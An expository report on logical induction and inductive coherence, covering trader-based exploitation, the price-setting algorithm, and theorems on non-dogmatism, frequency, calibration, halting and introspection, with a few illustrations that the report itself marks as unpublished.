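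For partitions, they also describe a more direct trader that waits for proofs, like the second trader in the table. It buys one share of each sentence in a triple if their prices add up to less than 1 − ε, and sells one share of each if they add up to more than 1 + ε. Selling is somewhat riskier because all three sentences may plausibly be true until the proof arrives. The trader would then owe 3 after taking in a little over 1, so it can lose nearly 2. This loss is still bounded, so the trader exploits any prices whose sums miss 1 by more than ε infinitely often. The same argument works for any fixed number of sentences.

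Logical inductors are inductively coherent, so the argument about the programs d_n also applies to them and shows that no logical inductor can complete every step in polynomial time. The traders it has to withstand, which run in polynomial time, are therefore faster than the logical inductor.

### Seven sentences, three of them true

Affine coherence covers more than partitions. Garrabrant and colleagues imagine seven sequences of sentences such that, for every n, exactly three of the seven sentences in position n are true, though it is hard to tell which three. One share of each sentence in position n is worth 3 in total in every consistent world, so the seven prices on the diagonal must add up to 3 in the limit.

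Suppose the reasoner has no information about which three are true and treats the seven alike. Each price is then about 3/7, or 0.43. If someone refutes one of the sentences, its price falls to 0, and the other six must rise to an average of 0.50 to keep the total at 3. If someone instead proves one, its price rises to 1, and the other six must fall to an average of 0.33. A companion theorem ensures that for large n the total stays close to 3 from day n onward, whatever the reasoner learns about the individual sentences.

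The constraint can also be an inequality. Suppose prg outputs 0 on input n whenever another program, helper, returns an error on n. A package with one share of "prg outputs 0 on input n" and minus one share of "helper returns an error on input n" is then never worth less than 0. So in the limit, the first sentence's price on the diagonal is at least as high as the second's.

The example with seven sentences illustrates the theorem but doesn't separate the two criteria, because inductive coherence gives the same total. For each of the 35 ways to choose three of the seven sentences, let a new sentence state that exactly those three are true. These 35 new sentences are a partition of truth, so their diagonal probabilities add up to 1 in the limit. Each original sentence belongs to 15 of the choices, and the new sentences for those choices, together with the original sentence's negation, are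 also a partition of truth. The original sentence's probability therefore approaches the sum of the probabilities of those 15 new sentences. Adding these sums over all seven original sentences counts each choice three times, so the total tends to 3.

For a difference between the criteria, it is easier to look at the probabilities of independent sentences.

### Sentences that nobody can settle

The statistician Dennis Lindley coined the name "Cromwell's rule" for the advice to assign probabilities of 0 or 1 only to logical falsehoods and truths. The obvious version for a reasoner with limited computation would forbid 0 and 1 for any sentence not yet proved or refuted.

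Logical inductors can break this version of the rule on any given day. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor remains one if its prices are changed on finitely many days. We could set every price to 0 on day 23, and no trader would gain more than a finite amount from it. Prices can also move away from 0 or 1 later, so a single extreme price is less serious than it would be for a Bayesian, whose probabilities can never leave 0 or 1 once they get there.

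The limits, however, follow the rule. P_∞(φ) is above 0 if T doesn't refute φ, and below 1 if T doesn't prove φ. Garrabrant and colleagues call this property non-dogmatism.

For the first half, suppose T doesn't refute φ but the price of φ tends to 0. A trader with a budget of 1 buys one share when the price falls below 1/2, another when it falls below 1/4, another below 1/8 and so on. It spends at most 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1 in total, but the number of shares it holds grows without limit. Since T doesn't refute φ, on every day some plausible world makes φ true, and each share is worth 1 in that world. The trader's plausible net worth therefore has no upper limit, so the trader exploits the prices.

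This covers single sentences. A theory with infinitely many axioms could still have probability 0 when each axiom has positive probability. For example, if the axioms were independent and each had probability 1/2, the first n would all be true with probability 2^(−n), which tends to 0. A stronger theorem rules this out. For any sequence of sentences that a program can list and that are jointly consistent with T, there is a fixed ε > 0 such that every sentence in the sequence has limiting probability at least ε. If the nth sentence is the conjunction of a theory's first n axioms, the whole theory therefore has probability at least ε.

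Logical inductors also share M∗'s lower bound for single sentences, up to a constant factor. If T doesn't refute φ and the shortest program that prints φ is k bits long, then P_∞(φ) is at least C × 2^(−k), with the same positive constant C for every φ.

### Why inductive coherence is weaker

M∗ avoids extreme limits because of how it draws its programs, but the definition of inductive coherence doesn't rule out such limits. Garrabrant and colleagues call logical induction much stronger than inductive coherence, but they don't give an example of a scheme that is inductively coherent and not a logical inductor. The following argument gives one. It is original to this report, not a published result.

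Let ψ be a sentence independent of T. Adding ψ to T as an axiom gives a stronger theory, T + ψ. This theory is consistent because T doesn't refute ψ. A program can also list its axioms. Garrabrant and colleagues proved in *Inductive Coherence* that an inductively coherent scheme exists for any such theory. Let R be one for T + ψ.

R is also inductively coherent with respect to T:

1. The contradiction condition doesn't depend on the theory, so R meets it.
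2. If T proves that each sentence of a sequence implies the next, then T + ψ proves it too. R's diagonal probabilities on that sequence therefore converge.
3. If T proves that three sentences are a partition of truth, then T + ψ proves it too. R's diagonal probabilities on every such sequence of triples therefore add up to 1 in the limit.

But ψ is a theorem of T + ψ, so the probability R gives to ψ tends to 1. T doesn't prove ψ, so a limit of 1 violates non-dogmatism, and R can't be a logical inductor over T.

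The trader who exploits R does the reverse of the buyer above. It sells one share of ψ when the price passes 1/2, another at 3/4, another at 7/8, and so on. If it sells a share at 3/4, it loses 1/4 if ψ is true, because it then owes 1, and keeps the full 3/4 if ψ is false, because it owes nothing.

| Shares sold | Price of the latest share | Total loss if ψ is true | Total gain if ψ is false |
|---|---|---|---|
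| 1 | 1/2 | 0.5000 | 0.5000 |
| 2 | 3/4 | 0.7500 | 1.2500 |
| 3 | 7/8 | 0.8750 | 2.1250 |
| 4 | 15/16 | 0.9375 | 3.0625 |

After k sales, the trader loses at most 1 − 2^(−k) in total if ψ is true and gains at least k − 1 + 2^(−k) if ψ is false. The price of ψ tends to 1, so it passes all of these thresholds and k grows without bound. T never proves ψ, so on every day some plausible world makes ψ false. The trader's plausible gains are therefore unbounded, while it risks less than 1 in total.

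For example, let T be Peano Arithmetic and let ψ be the claim that Peano Arithmetic is inconsistent. If Peano Arithmetic is consistent, it can't refute ψ, so R exists. R then meets all three conditions with respect to Peano Arithmetic, yet it becomes certain that Peano Arithmetic is inconsistent, even though there is no proof of a contradiction.

The seller does not succeed in this way against M∗, whose limits for independent sentences stay strictly between 0 and 1. This example therefore does not settle whether M∗ is a logical inductor.

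R can be inductively coherent for both theories because each condition of inductive coherence constrains the probabilities only if the theory proves certain sentences. A weaker theory proves less and imposes fewer requirements, so any scheme that is inductively coherent for a theory is also inductively coherent for every weaker one. The logical induction criterion doesn't carry over to weaker theories in this way, because a weaker theory leaves more worlds plausible, and a trader can profit from a world that the prices wrongly exclude. A logical inductor over T + ψ gives ψ a limiting probability of 1, which is too high for a logical inductor over T. A logical inductor over T isn't one over T + ψ either, because it keeps the limit for ψ below 1, and over T + ψ a trader could buy shares of ψ below their value forever.

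## How to set prices that no efficient trader can exploit

To show that logical inductors exist, we need an algorithm that computes prices no efficient trader can exploit. The problem is circular because good prices depend on the traders' orders, which in turn depend on the prices.

Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate the problem with the sentence χ, "My price today is below 50 cents". Suppose a trader buys one share of χ if its price is below 50 cents. In that case χ is true, so the trader pays less than 50 cents for a share worth $1. At any other price χ is false, and the trader sells a worthless share for at least 50 cents. The trader therefore gains at least 50 cents at every possible price.

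Such a trader would exploit any computable prices by betting on a later day's version of χ each time the deductive process settles the previous one. If the criterion covered traders like this, no algorithm could meet it.

This is why a trader's orders must vary continuously with the prices. Suppose a trader orders 10(0.5 − p) shares of χ at price p, up to a maximum of one share bought or sold. It buys a full share at 0.40, half a share at 0.45 and nothing at 0.50, and it sells a full share at 0.60. At 0.50, it gains nothing. χ is false at that price, so selling would be profitable, but a continuous trader can't sell at 0.50 if it buys at every price just below. Switching from buying to selling more steeply doesn't help, because the order still has to pass through zero.

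Garrabrant and colleagues interpret continuity as a limit on how precisely the trader can respond to the prices it sees. A small enough change in the prices makes almost no difference to its order, so it can't exploit the exact point at which χ changes from true to false.

### Orders as formulas

Each day, a trader submits a formula that gives the size of its order at every possible price. The algorithm needs the whole formula to calculate what the trader would order at prices that haven't been set yet.

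The formula can combine today's prices, earlier prices and fixed rational numbers using addition, multiplication, the larger of two values, and the reciprocal 1/max(1, x), which never divides by zero. Each of these operations is continuous, so every formula built from them is continuous.

These operations are enough for many useful strategies. For example, a trader can compare the price of φ with the price of "not not φ", then buy the cheaper one and sell the more expensive one, making each order as large as the gap between the prices. If the prices are 0.40 and 0.50, it buys 0.1 of a share for 0.04 and sells 0.1 of a share for 0.05. The two holdings cancel in every plausible world, so it keeps 0.01. As the gap closes, its orders shrink smoothly to zero.

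### The market maker

The algorithm has three parts. The first, the market maker, takes a single trader's formula and looks for prices at which that trader can gain almost nothing, whichever sentences turn out to be true.

We can treat two traders as one by adding their orders. Suppose only one sentence is for sale, at price p. One trader orders 2(0.7 − p) shares and the other orders 0.4 − p, where a negative order means selling. Together they order 1.8 − 3p shares, which is zero at p = 0.6.

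| Price | First order | Second order | Total order | Combined gain if true | Combined gain if false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.63 | −0.27 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0.3 | 0.15 | −0.15 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0 | −0.3 | −0.3 | −0.09 | 0.21 |
| 0.9 | −0.4 | −0.5 | −0.9 | −0.09 | 0.81 |

At 0.6, the first trader buys exactly what the second sells, so their combined gain is zero whichever of them profits. This price is a weighted average of 0.7 and 0.4, the prices at which the first and second traders, respectively, would stop trading. The 0.7 counts twice as much because the first trader responds twice as strongly to a change in price.

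Some orders don't cancel at any price. If a trader always buys one share, the market maker can set the price to 1, and the trader then pays 1 for something that can't be worth more. If a trader always sells, a price of 0 has the same effect.

### Many sentences at once

With several sentences, the market maker can't set the prices one at a time, because orders for each sentence may depend on the prices of the others. Garrabrant and colleagues use Brouwer's fixed point theorem to show that suitable prices exist. If k sentences are for sale, their prices are the coordinates of a point in a k-dimensional cube with sides of length 1. According to the theorem, every continuous rule that sends each point of this cube to a point of the cube sends at least one point to itself.

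In this case, the rule adds to each price the number of shares of that sentence that the trader orders at the current prices. Sales count as negative, so they lower the price. The rule then replaces any result above 1 with 1 and any result below 0 with 0. Adding shares to prices is odd, as the paper acknowledges, but it works. The trader's orders change continuously with the prices, so the rule is continuous too, and therefore some list of prices stays the same when we apply it.

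At those prices, consider any sentence φ:

- If the trader buys φ, the rule pushes its price up. The price can stay the same only if it is already 1, so the trader can't gain from the purchase.
- If the trader sells φ, the rule pushes its price down. The price must already be 0, so the trader can't gain from the sale.
- If the trader does neither, it gains nothing.

The trader therefore gains nothing in any world, even one that contradicts logic, so the market maker doesn't need to use the deductive process.

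Brouwer's theorem doesn't give a method for finding the fixed point, and applying the rule repeatedly may not lead there. In the example with two traders, the rule sends p to 1.8 − 2p, cut off at 0 and 1. Starting from 0.5, the price goes to 0.8, then 0.2, and then alternates between 1 and 0 forever, without reaching the fixed point at 0.6.

The market maker instead searches by brute force through all finite lists of rational prices. For each list, it calculates the trader's gain under every way of labelling the traded sentences true or false. On day n, it stops at the first list for which the gain is never more than 2^(−n). In the table above, a price of 0.5 would be acceptable on day 2, when the limit is 1/4, but not on day 3, when the limit is 1/8.

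This tolerance is necessary because the exact fixed point may be irrational. A trader that orders 0.5 − p² shares stops trading at p = 0.7071…, which no rational price matches. At 0.71 it would sell 0.0041 of a share and gain about 0.0029 if the sentence is false. That gain is within the limit up to day 8, but on day 9 the price must be closer to the fixed point. Prices close enough to the fixed point always meet the limit, so the search always ends.

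The trader's gains over all days add up to less than 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1. Its net worth is therefore bounded above, so it doesn't exploit the prices.

The forum post *bounded oracle induction* connects this argument with reflective oracles, which are imaginary devices that answer questions about programs that can consult the same device. Their existence follows from Kakutani's fixed point theorem, which generalises Brouwer's. The post suggests that logical induction could have been discovered through these oracles, and it rebuilds the algorithm from a version with limited computing power.

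### The budgeter

The market maker can set prices that any one given trader can't exploit, but the criterion covers infinitely many traders. If all their orders were simply added up and treated as one trader's, one trader's losses could offset another's gains. For example, if one trader gains 1 every day and another loses 1 every day, their total gain is zero, so the market maker would accept the prices even though the first trader exploits them.

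The second part of the algorithm, the budgeter, prevents this by limiting how much each trader can lose. Given a trader and a budget b, it calculates how much money the trader has left in each plausible world, which is b plus the trader's net worth there. If today's order could lose more than that in some plausible world, the budgeter scales the whole order down until the trader can afford the loss in every plausible world.

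For example, let the budget b be 1, and suppose the trader buys one share of φ at 0.40 on day 1. If φ is false, it has 0.60 of its budget left. On day 2 it orders two more shares at 0.50, which would lose 1.00 if φ is false. The budgeter multiplies the order by 0.6, so the trader gets 1.2 shares for 0.60 and can lose at most 1 in total, instead of 1.40. Once a trader's original orders would have brought its net worth to −b or below in a world that was plausible at the time, the budgeter cancels all its later orders.

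The budgeter scales the order before today's prices are known, so the scaling factor must also be a formula. The formula uses only the permitted operations, so the scaled order is still continuous.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove three facts about the budgeter:

1. It leaves a trader's orders unchanged as long as the trader's plausible net worth stays above −b.
2. The scaled trader's plausible net worth never falls below −b.
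3. If a trader exploits the prices, so does its scaled version for some whole-number budget b.

The third fact follows from the first. An exploiting trader's plausible losses have some limit, so a budget larger than that limit never affects the trader.

The budgeter also brings logic into the algorithm. If a trader holds one share of S and one of "not S", the pair is worth 1 in every plausible world. If the prices are 0.50 and 0.45, the trader can keep buying both without using up its budget. According to *market logic i*, another forum post, an earlier draft of the theory had a special rule that let traders exchange such pairs with the market maker for cash. The published version doesn't need this rule because traders can bet on every combination of sentences built with "and", "or" and "not".

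### The trading firm

The third part, the trading firm, merges all the budgeted traders into one. It first needs a list of every efficiently computable trader. No program can decide in general whether a machine always finishes in polynomial time, so the firm lists pairs of a machine and a polynomial. On day n, it runs each machine for the number of steps its polynomial allows. If the machine has not produced a valid order by then, the firm treats the order as zero. The list therefore includes every efficiently computable trader and no others.

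The kth trader on the list starts trading on day k, so only n traders are active on day n. Nobody knows in advance what budget a trader needs, so the firm includes a copy of each trader for every budget b = 1, 2, 3 and so on. It multiplies the orders of trader k with budget b by 2^(−k−b), then adds them all to get the merged order.

Each trader has infinitely many copies, but the sum of their orders is still computable. The firm can calculate a limit on how much a trader could have lost by day n. All copies with budgets above that limit place the same order, so the firm can add their weights and treat them as one copy.

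The weights also limit what the firm can lose. A copy of the kth trader with budget b loses at most b, so the firm loses at most b × 2^(−k−b) from it. For the first trader, these losses add up to at most 1/4 + 2/8 + 3/16 + … = 1. For the second trader they add up to at most 1/2, for the third 1/4, and so on. The firm's plausible net worth therefore never falls below −2.

As a trader loses money, its copies drop out in order of budget, and each further loss of 1 halves the weight of those that remain. Suppose the two traders from the table start with equal weights, and a similar sentence comes up each day and always turns out to be true. At a price of 0.6, the second trader sells 0.2 of a share and loses 0.08 a day. The price at which the orders cancel rises to 0.64 when the second trader's weight has fallen to a half, to about 0.67 at a quarter, and towards 0.70 as the weight approaches zero.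 Other traders on the list that keep buying above 0.70 can then profit and push the price higher.

### Why defeating the firm is enough

On each day n of the full algorithm, the firm uses all the earlier prices to produce one merged formula, and the market maker then finds that day's prices for it. Any sentence that the firm doesn't trade gets a price of 0, so each day's prices fit in a finite list.

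Suppose that some efficiently computable trader exploits these prices. It appears on the firm's list as trader k. Starting on day k instead of day 1 changes its net worth by only a bounded amount, so it still exploits the prices. For some budget b, its scaled copy also exploits them.

Let V be that copy's net worth in some plausible world. It contributes 2^(−k−b) × V to the firm's net worth. All the other copies together can have lost the firm at most 2, so the firm is worth at least

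2^(−k−b) × V − 2.

If V grows without limit, so does this amount. But the market maker keeps the firm's total gain below 1 in every world, so V can't grow without limit, and no efficiently computable trader exploits the prices.

The same inequality limits how much each trader can win. Since 2^(−k−b) × V − 2 is less than 1, V is less than 3 × 2^(k+b). For the tenth trader with a budget of 5, the limit is 98,304. For the hundredth with a budget of 10, it is about 3.9 × 10³³. Both are acceptable because the criterion requires only that some limit exists, but a trader late on the list could win an enormous amount before reaching its limit.

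### Running time and implementations

Garrabrant and colleagues give no running time for the algorithm. They describe the running time as underspecified because it depends heavily on the order in which the algorithm lists traders and rational numbers. They chose their definitions to make the proofs clear, and they call the algorithm theoretically interesting but impractical.

The market maker's search alone takes a huge amount of computation. With ten sentences and prices in whole cents, there are 101¹⁰, or about 10²⁰, possible price lists, and checking a single list means going through 1,024 ways of labelling the sentences true or false. The firm also has to run the traders. For any polynomial, some trader takes longer, so the running time of the whole algorithm eventually exceeds every polynomial.

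When MIRI announced the algorithm in 2016, it pointed out that Solomonoff induction, though impractical, had led to useful ensemble methods, which combine the predictions of many models. MIRI hoped logical induction might suggest new ones.

Alex Flint wrote a working implementation in Python and explained it in *Logical induction for software engineers*, which appeared on the forum LessWrong around 2022. The code includes the brute-force search, the budgets and the weighted sum, but users have to supply the traders, since listing every possible machine would make even small tests impractical. Its prices are therefore guarded only against those traders. There seems to be no published machine-checked proof of the construction.

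## What a limited reasoner gains beyond coherence

A sensible probability for the claim that the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of π is a 7 is about 10%. Nobody can compute that digit or knows a shortcut to it, but each of 0 to 9 turns up about a tenth of the time among the digits people have computed.

Inductive coherence doesn't require a probability of 10% for each possible digit. Stating the problem on the diagonal requires a digit position that grows with n. Garrabrant and colleagues use position a(n), where a is the Ackermann function. It equals 3, 7 and 61 for n = 1, 2 and 3, and a(4) has more digits than the observable universe has atoms. For each n, the ten sentences "the a(n)th digit of π is 0", "… is 1" and so on are a partition of truth, so their diagonal probabilities must add up to 1 in the limit. Ten values of 0.10 add up to 1, but so do 0.55 for the digit 7 and 0.05 for each of the others.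 The evidence for 10% is how often similar sentences have been true, and none of the three conditions refers to that frequency.

### Two attempts to learn frequencies

*Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test* (Garrabrant, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2015) poses a similar problem about first digits. According to Benford's law, the first digit in many collections of numbers is d with frequency log₁₀(1 + 1/d), which for a 1 is log₁₀ 2, or about 30.1%. Powers of 3 provably follow this law. The paper considers a fast-growing sequence of powers of 3. The first two are 27 and 3²⁷, or 7,625,597,484,987. The third is a tower of 3s more than seven trillion levels high, and nobody is likely ever to know its first digit. An algorithm passes the Benford test if it keeps to a set time limit and its probability for "the nth number starts with a 1" tends to log₁₀ 2 as n grows.

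An algorithm could pass simply by having 0.30103 written into it, so the paper also sets a general test. This covers any easily recognised set of decidable sentences that looks like repeated tosses of a biased coin with probability p. Suppose a program k bits long picks out some of the sentences within a time limit. Among the first m that it picks, the share of provable sentences must differ from p by less than

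c × k × √(log log m) / √m,

with one constant c for all programs. Genuine coin tosses would meet this requirement with probability 1, for some c. To pass the general test, an algorithm must give the sentences in every such set probabilities that tend to that set's p.

The paper's algorithm does this by comparing classes of sentences. To judge one sentence, it tests many candidate probabilities against every short program Y that defines a class containing the sentence. For each Y, it looks for another short program X whose class also contains the sentence, then measures the share of provable sentences in the overlap, as far as it has time to settle them. A candidate scores badly against Y if this share is far from the candidate for every short X. The algorithm compares the candidates by their worst scores and outputs the one that does best. If the sentence belongs to a coin-like set, the program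 that recognises the set can serve as X to give the true p a good score against every Y, and as Y to give every other candidate a worse score.

Garrabrant and colleagues proved that this algorithm passes the general test. It also passes the original Benford test if, as they assume, the first digits of those huge powers look like coin tosses. They left open whether the algorithm's estimates for an independent sentence converge, and whether any algorithm could both pass the general test and have coherent limits.

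*Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* (Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor, 2016) treats the problem as learning which forecasters to trust. A learner can consult a pool of forecasters, but it finds out whether they were right only after longer and longer delays. The paper shows how the usual method, comparing the forecasters' total losses, can go wrong.

Suppose two forecasters each make one prediction about the first toss of a fair coin, ten about the second, a hundred about the third, and so on, always before seeing the result of that toss. A forecaster who gives heads probability p loses (1 − p)² if the coin lands heads and p² if it lands tails. The cautious forecaster always says 0.5 and loses 0.25 per prediction, while the gambler always says 1 and loses either 0 or 1. If the first three tosses land tails and the fourth heads, the gambler has lost 111 in total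 and the cautious forecaster 277.75. If the fifth lands tails, the totals become 10,111 and 2,777.75. Which forecaster has the lower total loss keeps changing forever, even though 0.5 is the best possible forecast.

Garrabrant and colleagues' algorithm, EvOp, compares two forecasters only on a subset of their predictions, chosen so that each is made after the result of the previous one is known. At most one prediction per toss counts, so a forecaster who gambles gains little from a lucky toss. EvOp follows the forecaster whose worst score against any rival is lowest. They proved that EvOp converges to the best possible forecasts on any part of the sequence where some forecaster in the pool already makes them.

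EvOp learns very slowly, because the first 1,111,111 predictions in the example give at most seven usable comparisons. Its guarantee also covers random outcomes, whereas the output of a computation is fixed. Its inventors had no reason to expect that its probabilities for "this program outputs 1" and "this program doesn't output 1" would add up to 1.

MIRI announced EvOp and inductive coherence together in April 2016, as solutions to two halves of the problem of logical uncertainty. The methods for one half didn't seem to help with the other, and MIRI wrote that the two solutions "appear quite difficult to reconcile". Later that year, the logical induction criterion solved both halves.

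### Sentences that look random to the reasoner

The digits of π are not random, and someone with enough time can predict them perfectly. A useful definition of apparent randomness therefore has to depend on what the reasoner can work out.

Garrabrant and colleagues define it with weightings. A weighting gives each day n a number w_n between 0 and 1, and these numbers must add up to infinity. If they are all 0 or 1, the weighting simply picks out infinitely many days. A fast machine must be able to write down each w_n as a formula in the prices up to day n, using the same continuous operations as the traders' orders. Now take a sequence of decidable sentences φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, … and let t_n be 1 if T proves φ_n and 0 if T refutes it. The sequence is pseudorandom with frequency p, relative to these prices, if for every such weighting

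(w₁t₁ + … + w_nt_n) / (w₁ + … + w_n)

tends to p. In other words, no efficient way of selecting sentences, even with the help of the prices, finds a group that is true more or less often than the rest.

By the frequency theorem, if (φ_n) is efficiently computable and pseudorandom with frequency p, then a logical inductor's prices P_n(φ_n) tend to p.

The definition of pseudorandomness refers to the prices because a logical inductor may spend a very long time computing each day's prices. If it could compute the a(n)th digit by day n, its price for "the digit is a 7" would be close to 0 or 1. A weighting could then select the days with high prices, when nearly all the sentences would be true. The sequence would therefore not be pseudorandom, and the theorem would not imply that the price approaches 10%. This is why the example uses the Ackermann function to choose positions instead of, say,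 10ⁿ. But nobody has proved that the digits at these positions are pseudorandom, so the 10% figure assumes that they are.

To see why the theorem holds, suppose the digits are pseudorandom but the price of "the a(n)th digit of π is a 7" is below 0.07 on infinitely many days n. A trader buys one share on such a day, waits for the deductive process to settle the sentence, then repeats this on the next such day. (As in earlier sketches, this ignores the requirement that orders vary continuously with prices.) The trader's purchases are a weighting of the permitted kind, so in the long run a tenth of its shares pay out. After 1,000 settled shares, it has paid less than 70 and collected about 100.

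The trader may lose money at first. But the fraction of its shares that win tends to 10%, so after some day its settled shares, taken together, never again show a loss. It never has more than 0.07 invested in an unsettled share. It therefore makes unbounded gains with bounded losses, which means it exploits the prices. If the price is too high infinitely often, a similar trader sells shares.

Because the trader holds only one unsettled share at a time, the argument needs only weightings that place their weight just as slowly. A stronger version of the theorem therefore fixes a function f that sets how long to wait, and considers only weightings whose total weight between day n and day f(n) stays below some bound. It also allows p to change from day to day.

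### An inductively coherent scheme that gets every digit wrong

We can use the frequency theorem to show how much inductive coherence leaves open. The following construction is an illustration, not a published result. It assumes that nobody can efficiently predict whether the a(n)th digit of π is even or odd.

Let e_n be the sentence "the a(n)th digit of π is even", and let P be a logical inductor over T. At step n, a scheme called W computes the digit, however long that takes, and then conditions P_n on the wrong answer about whether the digit is even. If the digit is 4, for example, W gives each sentence φ the probability P_n(φ and not e_n) / P_n(not e_n). So W gives e_n a probability close to 0 when e_n is true and close to 1 when it is false.

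Yet W meets all three conditions. By the frequency theorem, P_n(e_n) and P_n(not e_n) both tend to 1/2, so the divisions cause no trouble.

- *Contradiction.* T refutes "⊥ and e_n" and "⊥ and not e_n", so P's probabilities for them tend to 0, and so does W's probability for ⊥.
- *Partition.* If φ_n, ψ_n and χ_n are a partition of truth, then so are "φ_n and e_n", "ψ_n and e_n", "χ_n and e_n" and "not e_n". P's probabilities for the first three therefore add up to nearly P_n(e_n), and dividing by P_n(e_n) gives nearly 1. The same holds with e_n and "not e_n" swapped.
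- *Convergence.* Conditioning on e_n or its negation hardly changes the probability of any fixed sentence φ, because φ doesn't help to predict late digits. More precisely, Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if T doesn't refute φ, conditioning P on φ gives a logical inductor over T with φ added. The frequency theorem applies to that one as well, so P's probability for e_n is near 1/2 with or without φ. In a chain of sentences that each imply the next, late members are hardly more probable than a suitable fixed member. W's diagonal probabilities for the chain therefore tend to the same limit as P's.

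So a reasoner can satisfy inductive coherence and still be almost certain of the wrong answer about every late digit. W will also be a useful test for the other properties.

### When correct probabilities look badly calibrated

A forecaster is well calibrated if about 80% of the claims it rates at 80% turn out true, and likewise for other percentages. W is badly calibrated, since the digit claims it rates near 100% are all false.

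For logical inductors, Garrabrant and colleagues prove a calibration theorem. Take an efficiently computable sequence of decidable sentences, and suppose infinitely many of the diagonal prices lie between 0.75 and 0.85. Consider the share of true sentences among those priced in that range so far. If it converges, its limit is between 0.75 and 0.85. If it doesn't converge, it still comes as close as we like to some value in that range infinitely often. (Prices near the ends of the range count only partly, which keeps the weighting continuous.)

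The second case can look bad even when the probabilities are right. Suppose a sequence consists of clusters of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 sentences and so on, and every sentence in the kth cluster says that the a(k)th digit of π is even. A reasoner who can't predict these digits should give each sentence a probability of 50%. The table shows what happens if the clusters alternate between true and false.

| Cluster | Sentences in it | Truth value | True so far | Share true so far |
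|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | true | 1 of 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 10 | false | 1 of 11 | 9% |
| 3 | 100 | true | 101 of 111 | 91% |
| 4 | 1,000 | false | 101 of 1,111 | 9% |
| 5 | 10,000 | true | 10,101 of 11,111 | 91% |

At the end of almost every cluster, the 50% forecasts look far too high or far too low. They match the share of true sentences only briefly, as on day 2,020, when 1,010 of the sentences so far are true. The coin tosses posed the same problem for EvOp. The basic frequency theorem doesn't apply, because the share of true sentences never converges. If the digits are unpredictable, the patient version applies, because a trader who waits for each digit can buy only a limited number of shares in any one cluster, and so the prices tend to 50%.

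Conditional probabilities, such as the probability of the 500th sentence given the truth values of the first 499, do not remove the problem. The n − 1 sentences before the nth have 2ⁿ⁻¹ possible combinations of truth values, and small errors in so many conditional probabilities would swamp any estimate of the nth sentence's own probability.

Calibration is also a weak property, since a forecaster can improve it by cheating. If only 70 of 100 claims rated at 80% are true, the forecaster can also rate at 80% another 50 claims it knows are true. Then 120 of the 150 claims are true, which is 80%.

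A stronger theorem concerns bias, the average amount by which prices exceed truth values. It holds for any weighting of the kind used to define pseudorandomness, so it covers any efficient way of picking out sentences that might be overpriced. If the weighted bias converges, it converges to 0. Otherwise, it comes arbitrarily close to 0 infinitely often. The bias always converges to 0 if the weighting picks sentences so far apart that a fast machine can learn the truth of each one before the next is picked. With the clusters, such a weighting would take one sentence from each of a series of clusters that are very far apart.

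### Learning early and remembering

A sentence about a late digit has a limiting probability of 0 or 1, because T eventually proves or disproves it. Affine coherence compares diagonal prices with limits, so it implies only that the price on day n should be between 0 and 1. Another theorem, preemptive learning, also covers the prices between day n and the limit.

Suppose (φ_n) is an efficiently computable sequence of sentences and, for every large n, the price of φ_n is at least b on day n or some later day. Then for any ε > 0, the price of φ_n on day n is above b − ε for all large n. Otherwise a trader could buy φ_n on day n and sell it when its price rose to b. Likewise, if for every large n the price of φ_n is at most b on day n or some later day, then its price on day n is below b + ε for all large n.

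For example, suppose the price of "the a(n)th digit of π is a 7" always spends some time at 0.10 before the deductive process settles the sentence. Each price is then at least 0.10 at some time and at most 0.10 at some time, so for large n it must already be close to 0.10 on day n. This shows that if the logical inductor is going to adopt such a pattern later, it adopts it by day n. It doesn't show why the price would ever reach 0.10, which the frequency theorem explains. W doesn't adopt later patterns by step n, since its probability for a true e_n is close to 0 at step n even though every e_n has a probability near 1 at that step or later.

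A logical inductor also keeps the patterns it has learned. Suppose p₁, p₂, p₃, … is an efficiently computable sequence of probabilities and P_∞(φ_n) − p_n tends to 0. Then, by the persistence theorem, for large n the price of φ_n is close to p_n on day n and every later day.

Inductive coherence doesn't guarantee this. Starting from any inductively coherent scheme, choose at each late step m a theorem "k = k", with k between m/2 and m, and give it probability 1/2 at that step only. Pick k so that none of the first log₂ m machines on a list of all fast machines prints that theorem at position m. There is always such a k, because there are far more candidates than machines to avoid. Every fast machine is on the list, so its sequence contains only finitely many of the altered values on its diagonal, and the scheme is still inductively coherent. But infinitely many theorems drop to 1/2 at some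 step after their own. (This example, too, is an illustration, not a published result.)

### Programs that halt and programs that don't

Garrabrant and colleagues show that a logical inductor can reasonably judge whether programs halt if a fast machine can list those programs, although no program can decide this for every program. Let m₁, m₂, m₃, … be such a list, with an input for each program.

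- If every program on the list halts, P_n("m_n halts") tends to 1, however long the programs run.
- If T proves of each program that it never halts, P_n("m_n halts") tends to 0.
- If none of the programs halts, P_n("m_n halts within f(n) steps") tends to 0 for every computable function f, even if T can't prove that the programs run forever.

The results are informative only in combination, because a scheme that gave every sentence probability 1 would also satisfy the first. The third result matters because T can't refute the claim that such a program halts, so by non-dogmatism the limiting probability of that claim stays above 0. A logical inductor therefore never becomes certain that the program runs forever, but it learns not to expect the program to halt within any computable time limit.

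These results follow from inductive coherence alone. In the first case, the claims that the programs halt are theorems that are easy to generate. In the second, T refutes all of those claims. In the third, T can refute "m_n halts within f(n) steps" because running the program for f(n) steps shows that the sentence is false, and the sentence is quick to write down however large f(n) is.

### Knowing one's own probabilities

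Since T can describe the computation that sets a logical inductor's prices, the inductor can assign a probability to the statement that its own price for φ_n on day n is between, say, 0.60 and 0.80. By the introspection theorem, for large n this probability is close to 1 if the price is inside the interval and close to 0 if it is outside, except when the price is within a small margin of an endpoint. The margin can shrink to zero as n grows. If it is 0.01 on some late day, the probability must be near 1 for a price of 0.70 and near 0 for a price of 0.85, but the theorem does not constrain it for a price of 0.795.

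W has no such knowledge of itself. For late n, e_n is true exactly when W gives e_n a probability below 1/2 at step n, and T can prove this equivalence by running W. Since W is inductively coherent, it gives the two claims nearly the same probability. So whenever W gives e_n a probability near 1, it is also almost certain that this probability is below 1/2.

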